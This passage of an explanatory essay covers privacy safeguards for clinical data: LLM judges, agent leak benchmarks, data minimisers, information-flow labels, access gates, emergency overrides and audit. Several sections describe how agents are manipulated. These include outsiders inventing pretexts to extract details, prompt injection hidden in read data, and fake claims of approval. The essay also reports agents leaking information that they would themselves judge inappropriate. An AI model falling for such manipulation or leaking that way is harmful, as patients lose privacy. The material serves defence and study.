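Older results show the same pattern. In *Privacy Checklist*, supplying Llama 3 8B with retrieved HIPAA clauses raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 87.9%, but it caught 9 prohibited flows instead of 11. With the clauses, its average recall across the three classes, counting each equally, was 76%, compared with its accuracy of 87.9%.

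The scores published in *GoldCoin* are enough to calculate the misses and false blocks for the 107 HIPAA cases. The last column of this table counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false block, as in the thousand-message example.

| Judge | Accuracy | Misses (of 20) | False blocks (of 87) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 81.3% | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the stories | 79.4% | 15 | 7 | 307 |
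| Mistral 7B, trained on the stories | 75.7% | 7 | 19 | 159 |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 56.1% | 12 | 35 | 275 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to give only a verdict | 53.3% | 1 | 49 | 69 |
| Forbid everything | 18.7% | 0 | 87 | 87 |

Permitting everything gives the highest accuracy in the table, but also the highest cost. Training raised Llama's accuracy by 23 points, mainly because the model labeled more flows "permitted", which also made it miss three more unlawful flows. The judge with the lowest cost is wrong almost half the time and is only slightly better than forbidding everything.

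### Judging and acting

In all of these tests, the model judges an information flow that someone else has described. An AI agent has to notice the privacy question on its own while doing another task. PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, tests this with 493 scenarios. In each one, an agent with access to tools such as email carries out a user's request, and the researchers check whether its final action reveals something it shouldn't. They judge leaks by social norms, so a leak is not necessarily illegal.

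*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) extended the PrivacyLens setup to images and tested, on the same scenarios, whether models can judge when sharing is appropriate and whether they act appropriately themselves. Each image appears in one scenario where sharing it is appropriate and one where it isn't. When asked whether the flow was appropriate, GPT-4o (May 2024) answered correctly in 88.5% of cases. Its precision and recall imply that it approved only about 10% of the inappropriate flows. When it had to complete the task itself, it shared the image in 90.4% of the inappropriate cases and leaked sensitive text in 43.7%. GPT-5 struck a better balance, so the gap varies between models.

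In the scenarios, the image is useful for the task, so the agent has a reason to send it. GPT-4o also wrote the scenarios and graded the leaks, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a gap between 10% and 90% is too large to attribute to the grading.

If models judge better than they act, one remedy is to make them judge before acting. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a set of instructions that makes an agent list each information flow in its planned action, decide whether to allow it, and give a reason. In an email with a job application, for example, the agent might allow the résumé but withhold the applicant's Social Security number. PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%.

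The researchers also built a live version of the benchmark, in which agents use real tools such as Gmail. They tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. With only a general instruction to be discreet, o3 leaked in 17.4% of the original two-tool tasks and 24.3% of the live ones. PrivacyChecker reduced these rates to 7.3% and 6.7%. In live tasks with three tools, it reduced the rate only from 28.6% to 16.7%. PrivacyChecker is still an LLM judge, so it can stop an agent from sharing information that the model would judge inappropriate to share if asked, but it can't correct the model's wrong judgments.

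Microsoft also tried training models to do this by rewarding them for finishing a task while sharing only the appropriate information. The leak rate of Qwen 2.5 14B, a 2024 model, fell from 52.9% to 33.9%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The leak rate of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its words. On examples built from templates, the probes distinguished appropriate from inappropriate flows of information almost perfectly. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. The rate fell to 5% when the researchers adjusted its activations along the directions for information type, recipient and transmission principle together.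 Some of the leaks therefore happened even though the model's activations contained the relevant distinction.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, found that the signal such a probe detects depends on the setting. They trained two probes on Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from 2024, to detect requests for information that the requester shouldn't get, one for insurance and one for scheduling. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of zero, which means they were unrelated. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model from 2025, a probe for harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance requests.

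This may be partly because the probes detect the topic of a request. Each setting has its own list of forbidden facts, and Das and Fioretto built a probe that was up to 98% accurate by combining separate probes for each forbidden fact. Either way, a clinic with a probe that works on its insurance correspondence needs to test it again, and probably retrain it, before using it on appointments or requests from employers.

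### What a better model could fix

Some of these failures should become less common as models improve, because a model that cites the wrong clause, misses a fact in the description or leaks something it would have classified as private already has the information it needs to avoid the mistake. When Li and colleagues gave models the correct parameters and the applicable law, accuracy rose under HIPAA, the GDPR and the AI Act, which suggests that better search and closer reading would help.

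Progress on the 214 court cases has nevertheless been slow. Asked directly, GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.9% in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.3% in 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 87.8% in 2026. The instructions differed, and with so few cases, chance can move a score by about four points in either direction. But models improved so much at other tasks over those two years that one would expect a clearer trend. Perhaps some of the labels are wrong, or some of the descriptions don't contain enough information to decide the case. A lawyer could find out by reading the cases every model gets wrong and checking whether each description supports the court's answer.

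In an older error analysis from *Privacy Checklist*, two of the researchers and a law student read GPT-4's answers on prohibited cases and found that the model tended to assume that legal conditions were met when the case description didn't mention them. For example, if a rule permitted a flow with consent and the description didn't mention consent, GPT-4 would treat the rule as satisfied and permit the flow.

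A better model could stop making that assumption, but it still couldn't supply a fact missing from the description. For example, "Ana signed a form, and the clinic sent the result" doesn't show whether her authorisation is still in force. LLM judges that see the full description therefore have an error floor, as classifiers that see only the message do.

When a description doesn't say whether an authorisation is still valid, the best answer is "permitted if the authorisation is still valid". The benchmarks accept only "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable", so they reward guessing. A fairer test would take pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, remove that fact from both descriptions, and give credit for responses that request it.

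In a clinic, that question is more useful than a guess because a program can often look up the answer in the clinic's records.

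## Access rules and labels that travel with the data

A clinic can consult its records to decide whether information may be shared. It can do this as a message is being sent, before an AI assistant starts a task, at each step of the task, or when someone requests a document. Checking early keeps information away from people and programs that don't need it, but the clinic knows more about where the information is going if it checks later.

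### Flows instead of words

A conventional email filter uses a single rule, such as "block any message that contains a test result unless a doctor sends it", both to identify information and to decide whether it may be sent. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (Shvartzshnaider, Pavlinovic and colleagues, 2017) separates these jobs. An extractor turns each email into one or more flows, each with a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about) and a type of information. A checker then compares each flow with written rules and a database of facts such as roles and permissions.

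If Ana Rivera's clinic emailed her blood test to her employer, the extractor would produce the flow

(clinic clerk, employer, Ana Rivera, test result)

With HIPAA's rules loaded, the checker would look for an authorisation and stop the email if it found none. The rule for treatment would allow the same email to Dr Osei, because the flow would have a different recipient. The checker receives the type of information but not the result itself.

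VACCINE's rules are written in Datalog, a simple logic language, so a program can check them for mistakes before anyone relies on them. The researchers wrote 15 rules from a university's summary of the US law on student records and tested them against ten statements that should hold. The rules failed all three common-sense statements, including one that a student may send herself her own data. They also let parents see a student's private information in an emergency but not the less sensitive directory information. The corrected set of 18 rules passed. A clinic could use such a test to find a missing rule, such as one letting patients see their own results, before it wrongly refused Ana hers.

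The team also wrote 43 rules for the energy company Enron, whose internal emails are public. The extractor produced 592 flows of personal information, mostly bank details and passwords, from the emails of 138 employees with known roles. The checker rejected 39 of them, including two harmless ones. The researchers inspected 200 of the allowed flows and found one that should have been rejected.

All three errors came from the extractor, which searched for keywords and generally assumed that each email was about its sender. One flow was wrongly allowed because the extractor recorded the wrong subject when a vice president shared a senior colleague's contact details. The researchers made up most of the Enron rules, so the test is better evidence about the mechanism than about any law.

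A modern classifier would recognise information types far better than a keyword search, but mistakes about the subject would still be dangerous. Suppose a clerk emails Ana another patient's result. If the extractor records Ana as the subject, the rule that allows patients to receive their own results will let the email through.

### Limiting what an assistant receives

An AI assistant that talks to outsiders can be tricked into disclosing personal information. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) gave assistants invented personal profiles and everyday tasks, such as booking a restaurant table. Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the details that the task didn't need when the outsider just asked for them, but only 45% when the outsider also made up a situation in which sharing them would be appropriate.

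AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. Before the conversation starts, a "minimiser" receives the user's task and data and selects the items the task needs. A second model then talks to an outsider, with access only to those items. The minimiser never receives the outsider's messages, so they cannot change its selection.

Suppose Ana's own assistant holds the sentence about her blood test. The minimiser should pass the sentence on if she asks the assistant to book an appointment with Dr Osei, but leave it out if she asks it to agree a start date with a new employer. If the employer's chatbot then writes that the company doctor urgently needs all recent test results, the model in the conversation has no result to reveal. If the request turns out to be genuine, the assistant can ask Ana to approve sharing that one item.

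With this design, Gemini Ultra protected 97% of the inappropriate details, with or without the attack. Under attack, it shared 87% of the details the task needed instead of 98%, because the minimiser sometimes left out something useful. Gemini Ultra had written the labels for what was appropriate, which probably raised its score. GPT-4 protected 87% of the inappropriate details under attack.

The design depends heavily on how precisely the user describes the task. When the researchers gave Gemini Ultra only a general area, such as "health care", protection fell from 97% to 69% with no attack under way. A clinic could use the same split for its billing replies. Describing the task as "answer the insurer's question about the test on 3 March" would work much better than "deal with insurers". The minimiser is still an LLM judge, and the split only stops outsiders from influencing it.

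### Labels that follow the data

For some tasks, the documents can't all be selected in advance, because an agent has to read one to find out which others it needs. Information-flow control handles this by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to whatever the agent makes from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft.

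A label can be a list of permitted readers. Suppose the clinic's agent has to answer the billing query from the earlier example, in which the insurer needs to know only that the blood test took place and why the doctor ordered it. The clinic has listed itself, Dr Osei and the insurer as readers of the visit note, but only itself and Dr Osei as readers of the result. If the agent reads both and writes a summary, the summary's readers are those on both lists:

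{clinic, Dr Osei, insurer} ∩ {clinic, Dr Osei} = {clinic, Dr Osei}

Before the agent sends anything, a fixed program checks that every recipient is on the list. It would stop an email to the insurer and allow one to Dr Osei.

A label stays with information even when a model rewords it. For example, "A.R.'s A1c came back at 8.2" keeps the label of the test result it came from, though a content classifier could easily miss it. But a summary that leaves the result out gets an equally strict label, because the program bases the label on everything the model has read, any of which may have influenced what it writes. Engineers call this problem "label creep". By the end of a long task, an agent may have read so many restricted files that it can't send its work to anyone.

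FIDES reduces label creep by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The agent could leave the result unopened, write its reply from the visit note alone, and send the reply to the insurer. If the agent needs to learn something from a variable, an isolated second model can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might treat such a yes-or-no answer more leniently because it carries at most one bit of information. That makes sense against an attacker trying to smuggle in instructions, but it is a poor guide to privacy, since one bit is enough to reveal whether Ana has diabetes.

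They tested FIDES against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read. For this, the labels also mark data as trusted or untrusted. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o fell for 152 of the attacks, and none succeeded once the program enforced the labels. The following figures show how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
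|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Better models lose less performance under FIDES. Its travel score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. The experiment hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so it doesn't show how many billing replies a clinic's agent would complete.

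FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what people can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent books a place on a diabetes course only for patients with a positive result, the organiser learns something from the booking even if it doesn't mention the result. *SPA* (2026) closes this gap by extending the label of confidential data to every action that depends on it. The booking would then need permission too, and the agent would probably have to stop more often.

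Missing labels are a more ordinary danger. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature in May 2026. If a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). This default is wrong for a clinic, because if one laboratory system were left unlabelled, FIDES would treat every result in it as public. *APPA* (2026) instead keeps track of unlabelled sources and allows a flow only if it would still pass once the source had its full label.

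A list of readers also leaves out purpose, so it can't show the insurer the result for a glucose meter claim but withhold it for the billing query. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a check at every step that depends on the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels. Because the check includes the task, the clinic could write a separate rule for each kind of claim.

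### A gate in front of the records

Thornton and colleagues propose Privacy Conductor, a design for organisations whose staff use a language model to search internal documents. The model can reach the documents only through a gate, so it receives only what the user is allowed to see.

The gate takes six inputs. Three describe the requester: their role, the context in which they hold it, and the people assigned to them, such as a doctor's patients. The other three describe the document: its subject, its sensitivity tier and the roles permitted to read it. The gate makes four checks in order, and refuses as soon as one fails:

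1. The requester has an active role.
2. The role is valid in its present context. A doctor doing administrative work does not count as a doctor.
3. The role is on the document's list of permitted roles.
4. If the document is about a person and its tier requires an assignment, that person is assigned to the requester.

There are seven tiers: public, internal, basic identifiers, standard clinical, sensitive clinical, financial and employment. All except the first two require an assignment.

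Suppose Ana's laboratory report is in the standard clinical tier and the clinic permits doctors and nurses to read it:

| Requester | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's doctor at the clinic | Permit | All four checks pass |
| The same doctor, doing administrative work | Refuse | Role not valid in this context |
| A doctor who isn't treating Ana | Refuse | Ana is not assigned to this doctor |
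| Billing clerk | Refuse | Role not on the list |
| Ana | Refuse | Role not on the list |

The gate does not read the text of the request, so adding "this is urgent and the director has approved it" has no effect. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, an unsupported claim of approval had led three of the models to look up far more than they needed.

The last row of the table shows that a gate can enforce an unlawful policy perfectly. The experiment's labelling instructions allow patients to receive only public material. A clinic that applied this rule to every request would refuse Ana her own result, although HIPAA requires disclosure when she asks. The gate also doesn't separately check the purpose of a request, so it can't distinguish treatment from recruitment for a drug trial.

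Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 invented documents and 24 invented people, including doctors, nurses, patients and billing staff. Every person requested every document, for a total of 2,520 flows. The written policy permitted 259 of them and refused 2,261, and the gate gave the right answer each time. This confirms that the program follows its policy, as a fixed program should, but it doesn't show whether the policy is good.

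In the test, the assignments accounted for 367 of the refused flows, where the requester had a permitted role but no connection to the patient. A system that checked only roles would have permitted 626 flows instead of 259.

### When models write the labels

Labelling every document by hand is slow, but a language model could label each one once and the gate could enforce those labels. Thornton and colleagues tried this with six models, running one both with and without extended thinking. Each model received the document, its title, type and subject, the lists of tiers and roles, and general guidance (for example, that clinical records go to clinical staff). The researchers then compared the labels and the gate's decisions with their own policy.

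| Model | Tier correct | Permitted roles correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
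| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models chose the correct tier for 78% to 86% of documents but matched the permitted roles on only 23% to 80%. The researchers traced every wrongly released flow to the list of roles. The policy permitted only 259 of the 2,520 flows, and the models' labels wrongly blocked between 10% and 39% of those.

A document contains good evidence of its tier. Ana's report mentions a diagnosis, which makes it clinical wherever the clinic keeps it, and the type of document alone settled the tier for 90 of the 105. But the report doesn't show whether the clinic lets nurses open laboratory reports. Two clinics could hold identical reports and have different, equally lawful rules, so a model that labels from the text alone would be wrong for at least one of them. Content classifiers have an error floor for the same reason.

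Without that evidence, the models guessed inconsistently. The last column counts the decisions that changed when a model labelled the same documents five times. A majority vote of the five runs hardly helped. It left 33 wrongly released flows for Opus 4.8, compared with 34 to 57 in single runs, and 66 for Sonnet 5, more than in any single run. Some of the variation comes from random sampling, which the researchers could not turn off for these two models. But even the most consistent model, GPT-5.4-nano, changed 13 decisions, nine of them about documents that the policy withheld.

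Anthropic's models wrongly added roles to access lists at least twice as often as they wrongly left them out, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly left out more roles than it added. If a clinic let a model write its access lists, its choice of supplier would therefore also make its policy stricter or looser, much as accepting a filter's default threshold does.

A single annotator wrote the correct labels for the experiment, so some of the models' apparent errors may be choices that another privacy officer would have made. This doesn't affect the finding that individual models gave inconsistent labels. The documents were synthetic and came from one imaginary clinic, and the design assumes that users act in good faith and have proved who they are.

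The models also had general guidance rather than a complete policy. The results show that a model cannot recover a clinic's access rules from its documents, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could apply written rules. A clinic could list the permitted roles for each type of document and have the model identify only the type. Thornton and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which a model drafts descriptive labels and an accountable person approves the roles, but they have not yet tested it.

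### Purpose limits at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, enforces limits on the purposes for which it can use a very large collection of data. It used to rely on conditions written into its programs and on a separate dataset for each purpose, with its own access list. Engineers had to audit these again whenever the code changed, which Meta (2024) says did not scale.

Its replacement, Policy Zones, is a form of information-flow control. A label on a dataset is linked to the purposes for which Meta allows the data's use. For example, Meta may use message delivery times, but not message contents, to train a spam filter. When a job reads the data, the system checks the job's purpose and requires the output to carry restrictions at least as strict as the input's. Before a database query runs, the system works out which tables the query would read and write, and blocks the query if the flow would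 break a rule. Meta (2025) reports that the system checks tens of millions of flows a day this way.

In a hospital's data warehouse, Ana's result might carry a label that allows its use for treatment and payment. A query that copied it into a billing table would run if the table had the same label, while a query from the marketing team would fail. This works because the hospital runs both queries and can record what each is for. Once the result reaches Dr Osei's practice, the label has no effect unless his software also enforces it. Even inside the hospital, someone could get around the label by registering a marketing job as billing.

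The system took years to get right. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three early approaches that Meta had to redesign, including a single policy for all its purpose limits. Meta's original rules could express intricate policies, but engineers struggled to understand why a query had failed. Meta replaced them with simple labels and moved the exceptions into a separate process called reclassification, which removes a label when the output no longer contains the sensitive information. Depending on the label, this may require a privacy-preserving calculation or an expert's review. If a hospital tried to put all of HIPAA's conditions into its labels, its engineers would probably also struggle to understand why queries failed.

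Meta also introduces new limits gradually. At first, the system only logs violations, so engineers can fix legitimate jobs before it starts blocking. Some programs are still too opaque for the system to track, so Meta keeps their data separate, as it did before.

Policy Zones relies on accurate information about what each dataset contains, and names can mislead. In June 2026, Meta gave the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or the number of seconds that a computer should keep a temporary file. Rewriting the model's instructions did not reliably fix the confusion, but showing the model where the code used the field did.

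Fixed rules now classify about 85% of the data assets. A language model handles the 15% that are new or ambiguous, using about 400 times as much computing per decision. The model receives a short summary of the evidence for and against each answer, with any privacy label removed so that the model can't copy it. When the model's answers show a stable pattern, Meta turns the pattern into a candidate rule, tests it against labels that people have reviewed, and runs it on real traffic without letting it affect decisions. A person must approve any rule that could change how the system protects sensitive data.

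This is close to the division of work that Thornton and colleagues recommend, since the model labels the data and people remain responsible for the policy. Meta's accounts are good evidence that such a system can run on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of its accuracy, because Meta reports how much the system processes and not how often its labels are wrong.

### Wrong, stale and coarse labels

A gate repeats the mistakes in its labels. If someone puts Ana's report in the internal tier by accident, the fourth check no longer applies, and every doctor and nurse in the clinic can open it. But the mistake is easy to repair, because correcting that one label fixes every later decision about the report, whereas an LLM judge's mistake may have no single cause that anyone can correct.

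Records of roles go out of date in the same way. If Ana's doctor hands her over to a colleague in June and nobody changes the assignment, the old doctor keeps access and the new one has none. Keeping the records current takes little computing time. In VACCINE's tests, checking a flow took 0.9 milliseconds with fixed records and 1.6 milliseconds when a record changed after each check. Getting staff to enter the change takes more effort. A clinic can avoid some of this work by taking assignments directly from its appointment system, but a doctor who sees Ana in an emergency will still need a way to bypass the gate.

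Labels on copies can also become outdated. Suppose an agent writes a summary for Ana's employer while her authorisation is in force, and labels the employer as a permitted reader. If Ana revokes the authorisation the next day, the label on the saved summary is wrong. A safer label would refer to the authorisation, so that the program can check that it is still in force before each disclosure.

Privacy Conductor labels whole documents, which is a problem when one document contains several kinds of information. If Ana's visit note includes a billing code, the clinic must either let the billing clerk read about her symptoms or withhold the code. The models were least accurate on such mixtures of clinical and financial material. They assigned the right tier to only 59% to 79% of standard clinical documents and 48% to 88% of financial ones, but to nearly all documents in the other tiers.

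The clinic could label each paragraph or field separately, but someone would have to maintain many more labels. It is also hard to tell which parts of the input influenced a given sentence in a language model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests estimating how much information each output contains about each input. This could reduce label creep, but someone would have to decide how much an email may reveal about Ana's diagnosis, and under HIPAA even a small amount can matter.

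Free text about several people is even harder to handle. Suppose a letter about Ana's daughter mentions that Ana has diabetes. A gate that stores one subject per document would treat the letter as the daughter's, so anyone who obtained the daughter's file would also see Ana's diagnosis. If the label instead allowed only people permitted to read both patients' records, the daughter's paediatrician might lose access to a letter needed to treat her. Forms with a separate field for family history would help, but doctors will still include some of that history in letters.

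### What remains for an output classifier

A gate controls which documents the assistant receives, not what it writes afterwards. Suppose a doctor asks about Ana and then, in the same conversation, has the assistant draft a letter to another patient's insurer. The gate correctly releases both patients' records to the doctor, but the assistant might put Ana's diagnosis in the letter. Thornton and colleagues leave this kind of leak outside their design. A classifier that checks the draft for any patient other than the one the letter concerns could catch it, because the text can show a second name.

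Detecting reworded information requires a more capable check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines labels enforced by code with a language model that compares each draft with the protected records. The model can catch a conclusion drawn from a record even when the draft and the record share no words, which a pattern matcher cannot do. It returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might reveal something about the record.

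A classifier can also inspect text that never came through the gate, such as a diagnosis that a clerk types into an email from memory. It can check the gate's labels against the documents, just as it can check the tags that senders add to messages.

The damage from a classifier's miss depends on what the classifier is used for. If it checks drafts after a gate has limited what the assistant received, a miss can expose only records that the user was allowed to see. If it supplies the labels that the gate relies on, one miss can open a document to everyone the wrong label admits until the label is changed.

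## Human review, emergency access and audit

A gate can run all its checks and still be unable to decide whether to permit a message. The clinic's register may not show whether Ana Rivera's authorisation is in force, or the decision may depend on a condition that Garg and colleagues' audit procedure leaves to people. Language models can also leave a case undecided, as when ContextLens returns "not sure". The gate needs to be able to refer these messages to a person instead of permitting or refusing them.

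### When a referral pays

Let p be the probability that a flow is unlawful, given all the facts the program has. A miss costs M and a false block costs F. Permitting the flow has an expected cost of pM and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so the better automatic decision costs

min(pM, (1 − p)F)

A review costs R, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they let through a share m of unlawful flows and stop a share f of lawful ones, referral pays when

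R + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F < min(pM, (1 − p)F)

Suppose a miss costs the clinic and its patients $1,000, a false block costs $50 and a review costs $10. The reviewer misses 10% of unlawful flows and wrongly stops 5% of lawful ones.

| Probability that the flow is unlawful | Permit | Refuse | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 | $49.50 | $13.48 | Permit |
| 4% | $40.00 | $48.00 | $16.40 | Refer |
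| 10% | $100.00 | $45.00 | $22.25 | Refer |
| 50% | $500.00 | $25.00 | $61.25 | Refuse |

On these figures, referral costs least between about 1.4% and 25%. Even at 50%, where the program is least certain, refusing outright costs less than referral, because a miss costs so much and a reviewer who catches nine unlawful flows in ten still misses one. A clinic that referred only the cases closest to 50% would therefore have its reviewers check the wrong messages.

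The reviewer's error rates depend on the reviewer having more facts than the program. Someone who reads only the message has the same minimum error rate as a classifier, so a reviewer needs to be able to check the register or call Ana.

The formula also relies on a good estimate of p. If a program is confidently wrong, as GPT-5.4-mini was when it permitted 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures, nobody refers the case to a reviewer. The clinic can find out how often this happens by sending reviewers a small random sample of the messages the program decided alone.

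### How often hospital staff override the rules

Many hospitals let staff open a record that the access rules would normally withhold, as long as they give a reason. This is often called "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. It works as an emergency measure only if staff use it rarely.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used exceptions to the normal access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs covered eight hospitals in March 2006, according to *My Notes*, reading notes on a University of Waterloo website. One mechanism, called actualisation, let staff open a patient's record after picking one of eight standard reasons or writing their own. Staff used the emergency mechanism, which opened a single document,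 too rarely for the researchers to analyse.

Røstad continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). According to Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* ("Access control in electronic patient records", 2014), the thesis found that staff in the Central Norway health region had used exceptions to open 17% of all records.

Hystad also obtained newer figures from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, whose record system had about 6,600 users. In August and September 2013, they opened records by exception 33,577 times, for these stated reasons:

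| Stated reason | Times |
|---|---|
| Internal checks and quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Inquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 |
| Emergency | 180 |

Emergencies accounted for about one override in 190. Secretaries averaged 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Much of the overriding was therefore for office work that the normal rules did not cover. Allowing overrides only in emergencies would have blocked more than 33,000 lookups, most of them probably legitimate. The hospital could reduce the number of overrides by writing rules for routine tasks, for example by giving a secretary access to Ana's record while an insurer's request is open. Røstad's thesis similarly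 recommends that access follow the process of care.

However, the reasons staff give for opening a record can be unreliable. The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires introduced access rules in July 2013 and asked staff for a reason whenever a lookup didn't fit them. Over the following year, about three million of 20.5 million accesses (15%) needed one. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) found that 52% of the reasons staff typed themselves were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. Over time, staff typed fewer reasons and more often chose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The paper compares this to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because they see so many.

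The answers that made sense were still useful. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of the typed reasons, and referrals and billing for about 12% each, so the hospital could add rules for all three. An override log may therefore be better for finding gaps in the policy than for catching improper access.

In smaller organisations, managers may not know that overrides happen. Australia's national health record system lets a clinician bypass a patient's access code to prevent a serious threat. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies that, according to the system's log, had used this function in 2022. In its report, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of respondents were apparently unaware of any such use that year, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access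 logs.

More than 63% gave no reason that matched the serious-threat provision, probably in part because so many did not know about the use. Among the others, a common reason was that the patient had consented, which may make the access lawful but doesn't make it an emergency. Only 5% gave no lawful reason. The emergency function had become a general way to get access, so a gate that logs every use as an emergency would hold misleading records.

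Hospitals can make this worse by adding unnecessary barriers. Some US health systems put a break-the-glass screen on the records of all their own employees, to stop colleagues from snooping. HIPAA doesn't require this, and the American Medical Association recommends the screen only for employees who ask for it (Henry, 2025, *Myth or fact?*). Showing fewer prompts would also make staff less used to clicking through them.

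### Explaining each access

A hospital can use a program to search its records for a reason for each access, instead of asking staff for one. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, which covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

An explanation in this method is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Dr Osei opens Ana's record and the appointments table lists Ana with Dr Osei, the chain has one link. If a nurse opens it, the chain might run from Ana to Dr Osei through her appointment, and then to the nurse who works with him. Each type of chain is a template. A program can search for templates that explain many accesses, and an administrator then approves the sensible ones.

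Appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of the accesses in the log. Most of these were repeat accesses, where the same employee had opened the same record before. An appointment, visit or document directly linking the employee to the patient explained only about 11% of first accesses. About 75% of first accesses were to the record of a patient who had an appointment, visit or document on file, but it usually named the doctor in charge and not the nurse or technician who opened the record.

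The hospital had no table of who worked with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. One group matched the cancer centre, and another matched the psychiatric service and included medical students on rotation there. With these groups, the program explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day.

Orders for laboratory tests, drugs and scans helped too. Direct links then explained 34% of first accesses, and longer chains that used the groups explained 73%. But longer chains produce more false explanations. To measure this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of random pairings of employees and patients. With all the data included, one level of grouping had a precision of 66%, so it explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

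A strict gate that required a direct appointment, visit or document would have blocked 89% of first accesses in Michigan. Some of these accesses lacked a recorded reason because the study's data covered only a short period, but a hospital's live records are also incomplete. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later added patients' diagnoses, which could explain why a diabetes nurse had opened Ana's record.

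For audit, the method's value lies in what it lets inspectors skip. Suppose a hospital can inspect 1% of all accesses, and an employee opens ten patients' records out of curiosity. If the inspectors choose at random, their chance of picking at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If they skip the 94% of accesses that have an explanation, the same work covers one in six of the rest. If none of the ten has an explanation, the chance rises to

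1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Even so, 6% of Michigan's weekly log would be about 270,000 accesses, far too many to read in full.

The repeat-access template also has a serious weakness. If the employee opens one neighbour's record ten times, the template treats the first access as explaining the other nine, and the inspectors' chance of detecting the snooping falls to one in six. Snooping often follows this pattern. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) recorded 326 repeat violations among hospital employees who had received no warning, and 313 of them involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. A hospital should accept a repeat access as explained only if the first access was itself explained.

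An explanation also shows only that an employee could have had a work reason to open a record. A doctor who has an appointment with Ana on Monday could open her record on Sunday to satisfy a relative's curiosity, and the appointment would still explain the access.

### Prevention and later audit

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, regard audit as essential for laws like HIPAA, because a check before information is shared can't always establish people's purposes and beliefs, or whether they will meet future duties. But an audit happens after the information has been shared, so its value depends on whether anyone can still repair the harm.

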